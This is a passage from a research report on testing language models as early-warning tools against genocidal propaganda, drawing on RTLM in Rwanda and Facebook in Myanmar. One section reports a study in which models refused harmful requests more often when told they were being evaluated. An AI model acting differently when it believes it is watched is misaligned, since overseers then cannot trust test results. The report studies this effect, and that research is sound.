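There will never be many historical cases to test on, so the results will be imprecise. A system that gave timely warning in eight out of ten past campaigns could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Historical tests are therefore much better at showing that a system works badly than at confirming that it works well.

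### Models that have read how it ended

Any large current model has been trained on thousands of texts about the Rwandan genocide. If it warns of mass killing when given a transcript of an RTLM broadcast, the warning may come from those texts rather than from the content of the broadcast. Instructing the model to answer as if it were March 1994 does not solve this. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from a model trained on modern text, and they note that historians also struggle to set hindsight aside.

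Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much hindsight can distort a result in finance in *DatedGPT*. They trained 12 small models on web pages collected up to different years, from 2013 to 2024, and used them to rate 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. When each headline was newer than the model's training data, a typical difference in rating corresponded to a difference of 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the next day's return. When the newest model rated all the headlines, including those from years its training data covered, the figure was 33.0, about a sixth higher. The distortion is probably much larger for mass violence, because far more people have written about the Rwandan genocide than about any company's share price on a particular day.

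Researchers can measure hindsight in a particular model. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests separately whether a model has memorised outcomes and whether that memory affects its forecasts. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses as a benchmark an investment portfolio based solely on a model's memory of past currency returns. The same idea would work for Rwanda. A researcher could give the model only the country and the month, with no transcript, and ask how likely mass killing is. The transcripts would count as useful only if the model's warnings were better with them than without.

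Another approach is to hide the identity of the case from the model. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI systems that trade shares, describes tests that withhold company names and dates. A researcher could likewise replace "Tutsi", "Kigali" and "RTLM" with invented names. This would help most with short passages. In a longer one, a model might recognise the case from a president's death in a plane crash, and cutting the crash would remove part of what made the broadcasts dangerous.

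Leaving *inyenzi* in a test passage reveals the case to the model. Replacing it with a made-up word hides its meaning, "cockroach", which every listener knew. Translating it turns a local code word into a plain insult, which is easier to catch. After each test, researchers could at least ask the model to guess the country, then report its results separately for the passages it recognised.

### Models trained only on old text

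A model trained only on text written up to a certain date has no knowledge of later events. Several teams have built such models for historical research. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English books, newspapers and other texts published before 1930. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM, whose training text ends just before the First World War. Their paper, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. A model with a cut-off in the early 1930s could in principle be tested on later Nazi newspapers without any knowledge of the Holocaust in its training data.

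It is difficult to keep later knowledge out of a model trained on old text. Talkie, for example, correctly named the US president of 1936, a date after its cut-off. Library stamps, modern introductions and wrong catalogue dates can let newer text into the training data. To check a model's cut-off, Luo and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to short descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-offs, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly flat across the whole period.

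These models are also weak, which is a larger problem. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 43% correctly and Talkie 56%, compared with 77% for a modern model less than a third of Talkie's size. A DatedGPT model with a 2016 cut-off would have no training data on the 2017 attacks on the Rohingya, but the DatedGPT family was trained on English web pages, so it could hardly process Burmese posts. The 2017 version also scored 23% on a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

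Nobody could build a useful model of this kind for Rwanda. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) cites a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text for each parameter. By that rule, a million words would support a model with about 100,000 parameters, less than a hundred-thousandth of Talkie's size. Kocur needed 3.1 billion words of old Polish to train a model with 349 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards, and there is certainly far less digitized Kinyarwanda from before 1994.

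Models trained on old text also learn its prejudices. Kocur warns that the Polish models, which were trained on texts from 1800 to 1918, produce antisemitic statements. A model trained on the European press of the 1930s might not flag Nazi propaganda as unusual, because so much of its training text resembled it. It would then imitate many readers of the time realistically but work poorly as a warning system.

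Using both kinds of model is probably the practical choice. A strong modern model gives an optimistic estimate because it has hindsight, while a period-bounded one gives a pessimistic estimate because it understands less. If both missed the same broadcasts, researchers could be fairly sure those broadcasts were hard to recognise.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026) found that language models refused more harmful requests after reading a note that said they were being tested. The researchers gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They repeated each request with a different note in front of it each time. The plainest note said only that the model was a helpful assistant, and the most explicit said that the conversation was a formal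 safety evaluation.

The explicit note raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points. Refusals rose in all 24 combinations of model and language, and the increase was statistically significant in 23. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3.9 points. The models' behaviour also changed when the note did not include the word "test". A note that an AI safety team would review the replies raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points more than a note that the company logged replies to improve its service.

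Garg and colleagues tested mid-sized models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect could be quite different in the leading commercial models. They also told the models about the test, whereas a model in ordinary use would have to infer that it was being tested. Historical material makes this easier, because few people other than researchers and teachers paste an RTLM transcript into a chatbot. A model that recognises the transcript may well behave as if it were being tested, and it would then refuse more often than it would for a propagandist in a present-day conflict.

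Researchers could estimate how much a transcript's fame affects refusals by running every request in two forms, one with the famous transcript and one with an unfamiliar passage of similar meaning from a lesser-known conflict. They could also vary the note before the request, as Garg and colleagues did. If the refusal rate changed a lot, the lower figure would be safer to rely on.

### Survivors, labellers and access to the material

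The people best able to label RTLM broadcasts are native Kinyarwanda speakers who remember the early 1990s, and many of them lost relatives in the genocide. Richards and colleagues warn that working with the original recordings could retraumatize people and that the subject remains politically sensitive in Rwanda. A responsible project would tell labellers beforehand what they would read, pay them properly, limit their hours and let them stop without losing pay. Garg and colleagues did the labelling themselves with coworkers instead of hiring workers, got everyone's consent and let anyone stop at any time. Consent and the freedom to stop are reasonable minimum standards, but the material in that study was much milder than a broadcast that names a labeller's home village.

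Some of the people whose names and locations RTLM broadcast may still be alive, so researchers should remove those details before giving the material to labellers who don't need them and before sending it to a company's servers. Survivors' organizations should also have a say in whether the project goes ahead and how it describes its results, since their communities bear most of the risk and will get little of the benefit.

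Testing refusals carries an additional danger because each failure produces new propaganda, perhaps better adapted to a present-day audience than the original. Researchers could cap replies at a sentence or two, which is usually enough to tell compliance from refusal, and delete them after scoring. If they find that a model readily helps in one language, they should tell its developer before they publish, because a propagandist could use the same finding to choose a model.

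Archives and researchers differ on how much to release. France Génocide Tutsi publishes hate broadcasts openly because, it says, they are evidence that the genocide was planned. Global Witness withheld most of the wording of its adverts but offered it to researchers who asked. Garg and colleagues put all 47,880 of their models' replies online with a content warning, including replies that comply with harmful requests. For the Rwandan transcripts, the choice is partly legal because the University of Texas says in its record for the tribunal's *UNICTR RTLM Tape 212* that republishing the file requires the copyright holder's permission.

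Controlled access is the better choice for a historical test. The team could publish its definitions, code and scores, and share the labelled passages only with researchers who sign an agreement. This would protect survivors and help keep the test valid. If the passages and labels are on the open web, developers may collect them as training data, and later models would have been trained on the answers.

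## Have past warnings been acted on, and what are the dangers of acting?

A monitoring system that passed every historical test would still save nobody if the people it warned did nothing. In Rwanda and Myanmar, people there gave specific warnings to organizations that had the power to respond, and those organizations did little. Some of their reasons were weak, but others were based on the real danger that a response can itself hurt people.

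### Warnings in Rwanda before April 1994

The earliest warnings came two years before the Rwandan genocide. According to Article 19's *Broadcasting Genocide*, Human Rights Watch reported in February 1992 that most leading Rwandan activists believed the government kept lists of people to assassinate. UN investigator Bacre Waly Ndiaye found that in April 1993 two party militias were massacring civilians and inciting violence against Tutsi.

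In January 1994 Dallaire, the peacekeepers' commander, sent UN headquarters a message now known as the "genocide fax". It reported hidden weapons, a plot to kill Belgian peacekeepers and members of parliament, and lists of Tutsi, according to *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*. The recipients included Kofi Annan, who then ran UN peacekeeping. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons, but headquarters forbade the raid, saying it exceeded the mission's mandate. Instead, it told him to inform President Habyarimana, whose party ran one of the militias.

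The peacekeepers did stop several unauthorized planeloads of arms at Kigali airport that January and February. But a more accurate warning would probably not have changed headquarters' answer. Dallaire's fax described weapons, plotters and intended victims, far more than anyone could learn by counting dehumanizing words on the radio.

### Why the United States did not jam RTLM

Once the killing had begun, the US government considered jamming the radio station RTLM by transmitting on its frequency so that listeners couldn't hear it. *Rwandan Radios* (Mann, 1994), a State Department memo of 3 May, described the station's output as hard-line anti-Tutsi invective. Prudence Bushnell, a senior State Department official, pushed for jamming, according to The Nation's *What the West Gets Wrong About the Rwandan Genocide*.

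The Pentagon gave its first answer on 5 May in *Rwanda* (Wisner, 1994), a one-page memo to the deputy national security adviser that recommended helping the relief effort instead of jamming. The Independent's *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda* quotes the memo's description of jamming as "an ineffective and expensive mechanism that will not accomplish the objective".

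Senator Edward Kennedy tried again on 1 June in his *Letter to The Honorable Warren Christopher, Secretary of State* (Kennedy, 1994). He pointed to a day in mid-May when RTLM had appealed for an end to the killing, apparently because the UN's human rights chief was about to visit. Human rights groups noticed a marked drop in deaths that day. Both the calls to kill and the killing resumed after the visit. This suggests that the radio controlled the militias, but their leaders could also have called them off directly to impress the visitor. In that case, jamming the station would not have changed the militias' orders.

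The fullest statement of the reasons against jamming the broadcasts is a declassified memo of 9 June 1994 in the US Department of Defense file *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994). No ground station outside Rwanda could jam them, so the military would have needed Commando Solo, a vulnerable aircraft that cost about $8,500 an hour to fly. To be fully effective, it would have had to jam the broadcasts day and night until the massacres stopped. Government lawyers thought that jamming by the United States alone would violate international agreements on transmissions. Jamming through the UN would probably have required a mandate under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Security Council to authorize force. The memo also warned that whoever did the jamming would no longer look neutral.

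The memo does not mention free speech, though later accounts often add it to this list. *U.N. Hate-Radio Jamming Would Send Wrong Signal*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article, did oppose a proposed UN jamming unit on free-speech grounds. It argued that such a unit would amount to international censorship and that the UN could set up competing stations instead, as it had in Rwanda.

The cost objection is weak. Ten weeks of continuous jamming at $8,500 an hour would have cost about $14 million, and by 20 July the State Department was passing $19 million to the UN for the relief operation. The legal objection was more serious but not permanent. Within two weeks of the memo, the Security Council gave France a Chapter VII mandate to send troops to Rwanda.

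The doubt about whether jamming would have worked is better supported. Most of the killing took place in April, and the Pentagon was asked about jamming only late that month. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott is right that RTLM's broadcasts account for about 10% of participation in the genocide, jamming from May onwards could have prevented only part of that.

A year later the Pentagon was more willing to act. In July 1995 Hutu extremists were broadcasting anti-Tutsi propaganda from near the border between Burundi and Zaire. Officials suggested that if local forces couldn't find and destroy the transmitter, the United States should at least help Burundi's government buy jamming equipment and train people to use it. Burundi would then have done the jamming itself, which would have avoided some of the legal trouble. But that September, according to the same file, the US ambassador considered Burundi's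 Tutsi-led army the main cause of deaths in the country. The equipment would have gone to a government whose soldiers were doing much of the killing, and which could have used it against critics as easily as against extremists.

### What Facebook heard between 2012 and 2017

Myanmar Internet Project's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022) lists the warnings that local activists gave Facebook, or knew it had received, and what the company did about them:

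| Date | Warning | Facebook's response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012, October 2013 | Htaike Htaike Aung, co-founder of the Myanmar group MIDO, briefed executives at two conferences about hate speech and followed up by email | No reply |
| Late 2013 | The journalist Aela Callan warned a vice-president of communal violence and genocide | Referred Callan to a team that worked on bullying |
| 2014 | Activists and researchers briefed staff, with Susan Benesch's help | Translated the reporting tool into Burmese |
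| March and May 2015 | Two campaigners visited headquarters. One told an employee that a genocide of the Rohingya was possible | Concentrated on translated rules, campaign materials and videos |
| October 2016 | Local groups flagged dangerous posts as violence grew in Rakhine State | Usually removed the flagged copy but left duplicates up |
| June 2017 | Local groups had been asking for more contacts who knew the language and the country | Advised them to use the reporting tool as well |
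| 9 September 2017 | Victoire Rio, of the Yangon technology centre Phandeeyar, wrote that a Messenger campaign could set off violence across the country | Barely replied |

The reporting tool was of little use without enough people to read the reports. When Myanmar voted in November 2015, Facebook had four Burmese-speaking reviewers for 7.5 million users. In June 2017 a manager said reviews took six hours on average, but the activists' data later showed a median closer to 48 hours. The system often closed unread reports and told users that the post didn't break the rules. Human Rights Myanmar suspected something similar in 2026.

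Facebook's rules also hindered its response. The company decided that posts urging Buddhist nationalists to take bamboo sticks and attack a Muslim conference did not meet its threshold for incitement. Its policy was to show false information to fewer people rather than remove it, and this applied even to claims that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques.

These activists had given many of the warnings themselves, and they wrote the list five years later, when it was clear which warnings had come true. A company that operates in most of the world must also hear many predictions of disaster that turn out to be wrong. But Facebook could have done most of what the activists wanted without believing that genocide was coming. More Burmese speakers and a way to find copied posts would have been useful even in a country without violence. Besides the activists' warnings, the company had the example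 of Mandalay, where in 2014 a false rumour of rape that the monk Wirathu shared on Facebook set off riots that killed two people.

Independent monitors noticed the danger too. According to Amnesty International, the Institute for War and Peace Reporting had followed hate speech in Myanmar for two years and saw it become "more targeted and militaristic". It published this finding on 12 September 2017, more than two weeks after the army's attacks began. A later analysis of 15,000 posts from a nationalist Facebook group would have given no advance warning either, since activity in the group jumped on 24 and 25 August, as the crisis broke.

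### Who could act on a warning now

The UN's Office on Genocide Prevention exists to pass on such warnings. Kofi Annan, by then Secretary-General, created it in 2004 because the UN had lacked an early-warning system in Rwanda. Chaloka Beyani, a Zambian lawyer, became Special Adviser in August 2025 after two officials had held the post temporarily (United Nations, *Chaloka Beyani*, 2025).

Beyani described the office's methods in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *EVAP Ep 55 Special Adviser Beyani* (2026). Staff gather information from across the UN, compare it with a list of risk factors and send the Secretary-General a note recommending action. The Secretary-General may then take it to the Security Council. The office can't rule that a genocide is happening or order anyone to act. It has no staff in the field, so it relies on the UN's resident coordinators in more than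 100 countries.

The office's budget is also small. The United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) proposed $3.28 million for 2026, down from $3.39 million approved for 2025. The proposed amount would pay for about 16 days of the jamming aircraft at 1994 prices. The UN's human rights office, which supplies much of the information, is in worse financial trouble. Its head said in Arab News' *UN human rights office in ‘survival mode’ amid major funding cuts* that it was $90 million short of what it needed for the year and had cut 300 jobs and some of its work on Myanmar.

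Beyani's office has taken the situation in Sudan to the Secretary-General and the Security Council. In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, captured the city of El Fasher in Darfur and massacred civilians there. Beyani concluded that the group had moved from confining non-Arab communities in camps to exterminating them. He and the African Union's adviser, Adama Dieng, then divided the work of pressing the two sides for a ceasefire and safe routes for civilians. But any stronger measures were up to the Security Council.

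States have more power and a legal duty to use it. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a state must act as soon as it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. It must use the means reasonably available to it, and courts expect more of states with more influence over the killers. However, a state that ignores a warning breaches this duty only if genocide takes place. The African Union's founding treaty also lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, but Beyani says officials are still trying to agree on how to use that power.

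Some governments are cutting the staff who would receive the warnings. In a speech to the UN Human Rights Council (*UN Human Rights Council 59*), the UK's human rights ambassador, Sanders, said that early warning was critical and that states also had to act on the signs. The National (2026) reported in April that the Foreign Office was reducing its conflict and atrocity prevention work. The division concerned had issued warnings about Sudan. The government said it was still investing heavily in conflict prevention.

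Platforms can act faster than any of these bodies because they can remove a post or stop recommending it within minutes. Meta adopted a crisis protocol after its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, recommended one. In summer 2024, false claims that a Muslim asylum seeker had murdered three girls in Southport set off anti-Muslim riots in Britain. Meta designated the UK a high-risk location about a week after the riots began, and the board later criticized it for acting too slowly. The board can order Meta to remove or restore a particular post, but Meta can reject its broader recommendations. The board did not rule on three posts from the riots until April 2025.

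The European Commission has stronger powers over platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest ones must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It can also require them to take special measures in a crisis, but only if the crisis threatens public security or health in the EU, so a campaign in Burmese against people in Rakhine would not qualify.

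AI developers can refuse requests, close accounts and tell platforms or governments what they have found. The Genocide Convention binds states, not companies, so it doesn't require developers to pass on warnings. A developer that did pass one on would have to choose whom to tell, which is hard when the government itself is planning the attack.

### Laws against hatred that silence critics and minorities

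Governments can respond to a warning by prosecuting speakers, and they sometimes prosecute people who aren't dangerous. In 2010 the Rwandan opposition politician Victoire Ingabire visited the national genocide memorial and asked why it did not also commemorate Hutu victims. Rwandan courts later convicted her of conspiracy and of minimizing the genocide, and sentenced her to 15 years in prison. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights held that Rwanda had violated her freedom of expression. Rwanda has better reasons than most countries to restrict speech about the genocide, but those reasons also make the restrictions easier to abuse.

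In 2019, Sri Lankan police arrested a woman from the country's Muslim minority under a law against inciting religious hatred. Her dress had a ship's wheel printed on it, which they mistook for a Buddhist symbol. The law was meant to carry out Sri Lanka's duty under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights to prohibit incitement.

The usual safeguard is the six-factor Rabat test. It would have ruled out the Sri Lankan arrest, because a dress pattern shows no intent and is unlikely to cause violence. But the test works only if police and judges apply it, and a government that wants to jail its critics may not let them. A warning project can partly protect itself by not giving police the names of ordinary users.

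Automatic removal can also silence the wrong people. The Myanmar Internet Project found that Facebook's mistaken removals disproportionately affected activists and the media outlets that were most outspoken about politics. The project wants independent audits of the word lists and classifiers that platforms use.

### Data that could reach the persecutors

Monitoring can also endanger the people it is meant to protect. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN's refugee agency had collected fingerprints and other personal details from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Bangladesh's government then gave Myanmar data on at least 830,000 of them so that Myanmar could assess who might return. Many had fled Myanmar's army only a few years earlier. The agency replied that it had asked the refugees for consent, but most of those Human Rights Watch interviewed said they had not understood or agreed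 to this.

The refugee agency was registering people for aid, but a project that monitors speech could make the same mistake. To find threats against a minority, analysts may collect posts by its members, along with their locations and contacts. A developer that searches conversations for signs of violence would also read messages from frightened people asking where to hide. A government that seized either set of data could use it to find people to attack.

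The best protection is not to record who belongs to the threatened group. A project can follow officials, broadcasters and large public pages without that information. If it needs reports from victims, it can remove names and exact locations, delete the originals on a fixed schedule and keep the rest outside the country.

### Removal that destroys evidence

A post that incites killing can later help convict its author, so deleting it may protect the author as well as the victims. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked online material it had cited in its reports, mostly over the previous five years, and found 11% had disappeared. Users had probably deleted some of it themselves, but platforms now remove much violent material automatically, sometimes before anyone outside the company can copy it.

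Facebook avoided the worst of this problem in Myanmar because it kept the pages it took down. The Gambia went to an American court to get access to them, and in 2021 a judge ordered Facebook to hand them over. Facebook objected that a privacy law prevented this, and a more senior judge overturned much of the order later that year.

Human rights groups have proposed an independent archive where platforms would deposit the content they remove and investigators could apply to see it. The archive would preserve evidence, but it would also hold videos of victims and the names of witnesses, so it would need at least as much protection as the monitoring data.

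### Warnings that spread fear

In 2017, false Messenger warnings of violence on 11 September gave Myanmar's Buddhists and Muslims a reason to arm themselves against each other. Rio reported the warnings to Facebook two days before that date. Other false reports described armed militants heading for a particular town, and some included a forged memo that looked like leaked intelligence.

A genuine public alert would have looked much like these messages. If a monitoring project announced that Muslims in one district were in danger, some Buddhists there might conclude that a fight was coming and prepare for it. A false alarm could therefore help cause the violence it predicted, and after several false alarms people might ignore a true one.

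Rio's email avoided this danger because it went privately to a company that could have stopped the messages. The UN office also works mostly in private. Under its founding instructions, the Special Adviser should speak publicly only rarely, so that the Secretary-General has time to act. Beyani says the office's title alone alarms governments, which ask whether it is accusing them of planning genocide. For the first half of 2026, the United Nations' *Public statements by the Special Advisers* lists a statement on a Costa Rican motion against hate speech, a commemoration in Kigali and a speech at a meeting in Europe.

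Private warnings are easy to ignore, though, as Dallaire and the activists in Myanmar found. A reasonable compromise is to warn privately first and set a date for going public if no one acts. The public warning could tell people where to find help and which rumours are false, without predicting an attack by their neighbours. Local people would need to check the warning before it is issued. Beyani's office is reviving committees of officials, civil society and traditional leaders in Africa's Great Lakes region. These committees could check the warnings if their government members are not part of the threat.
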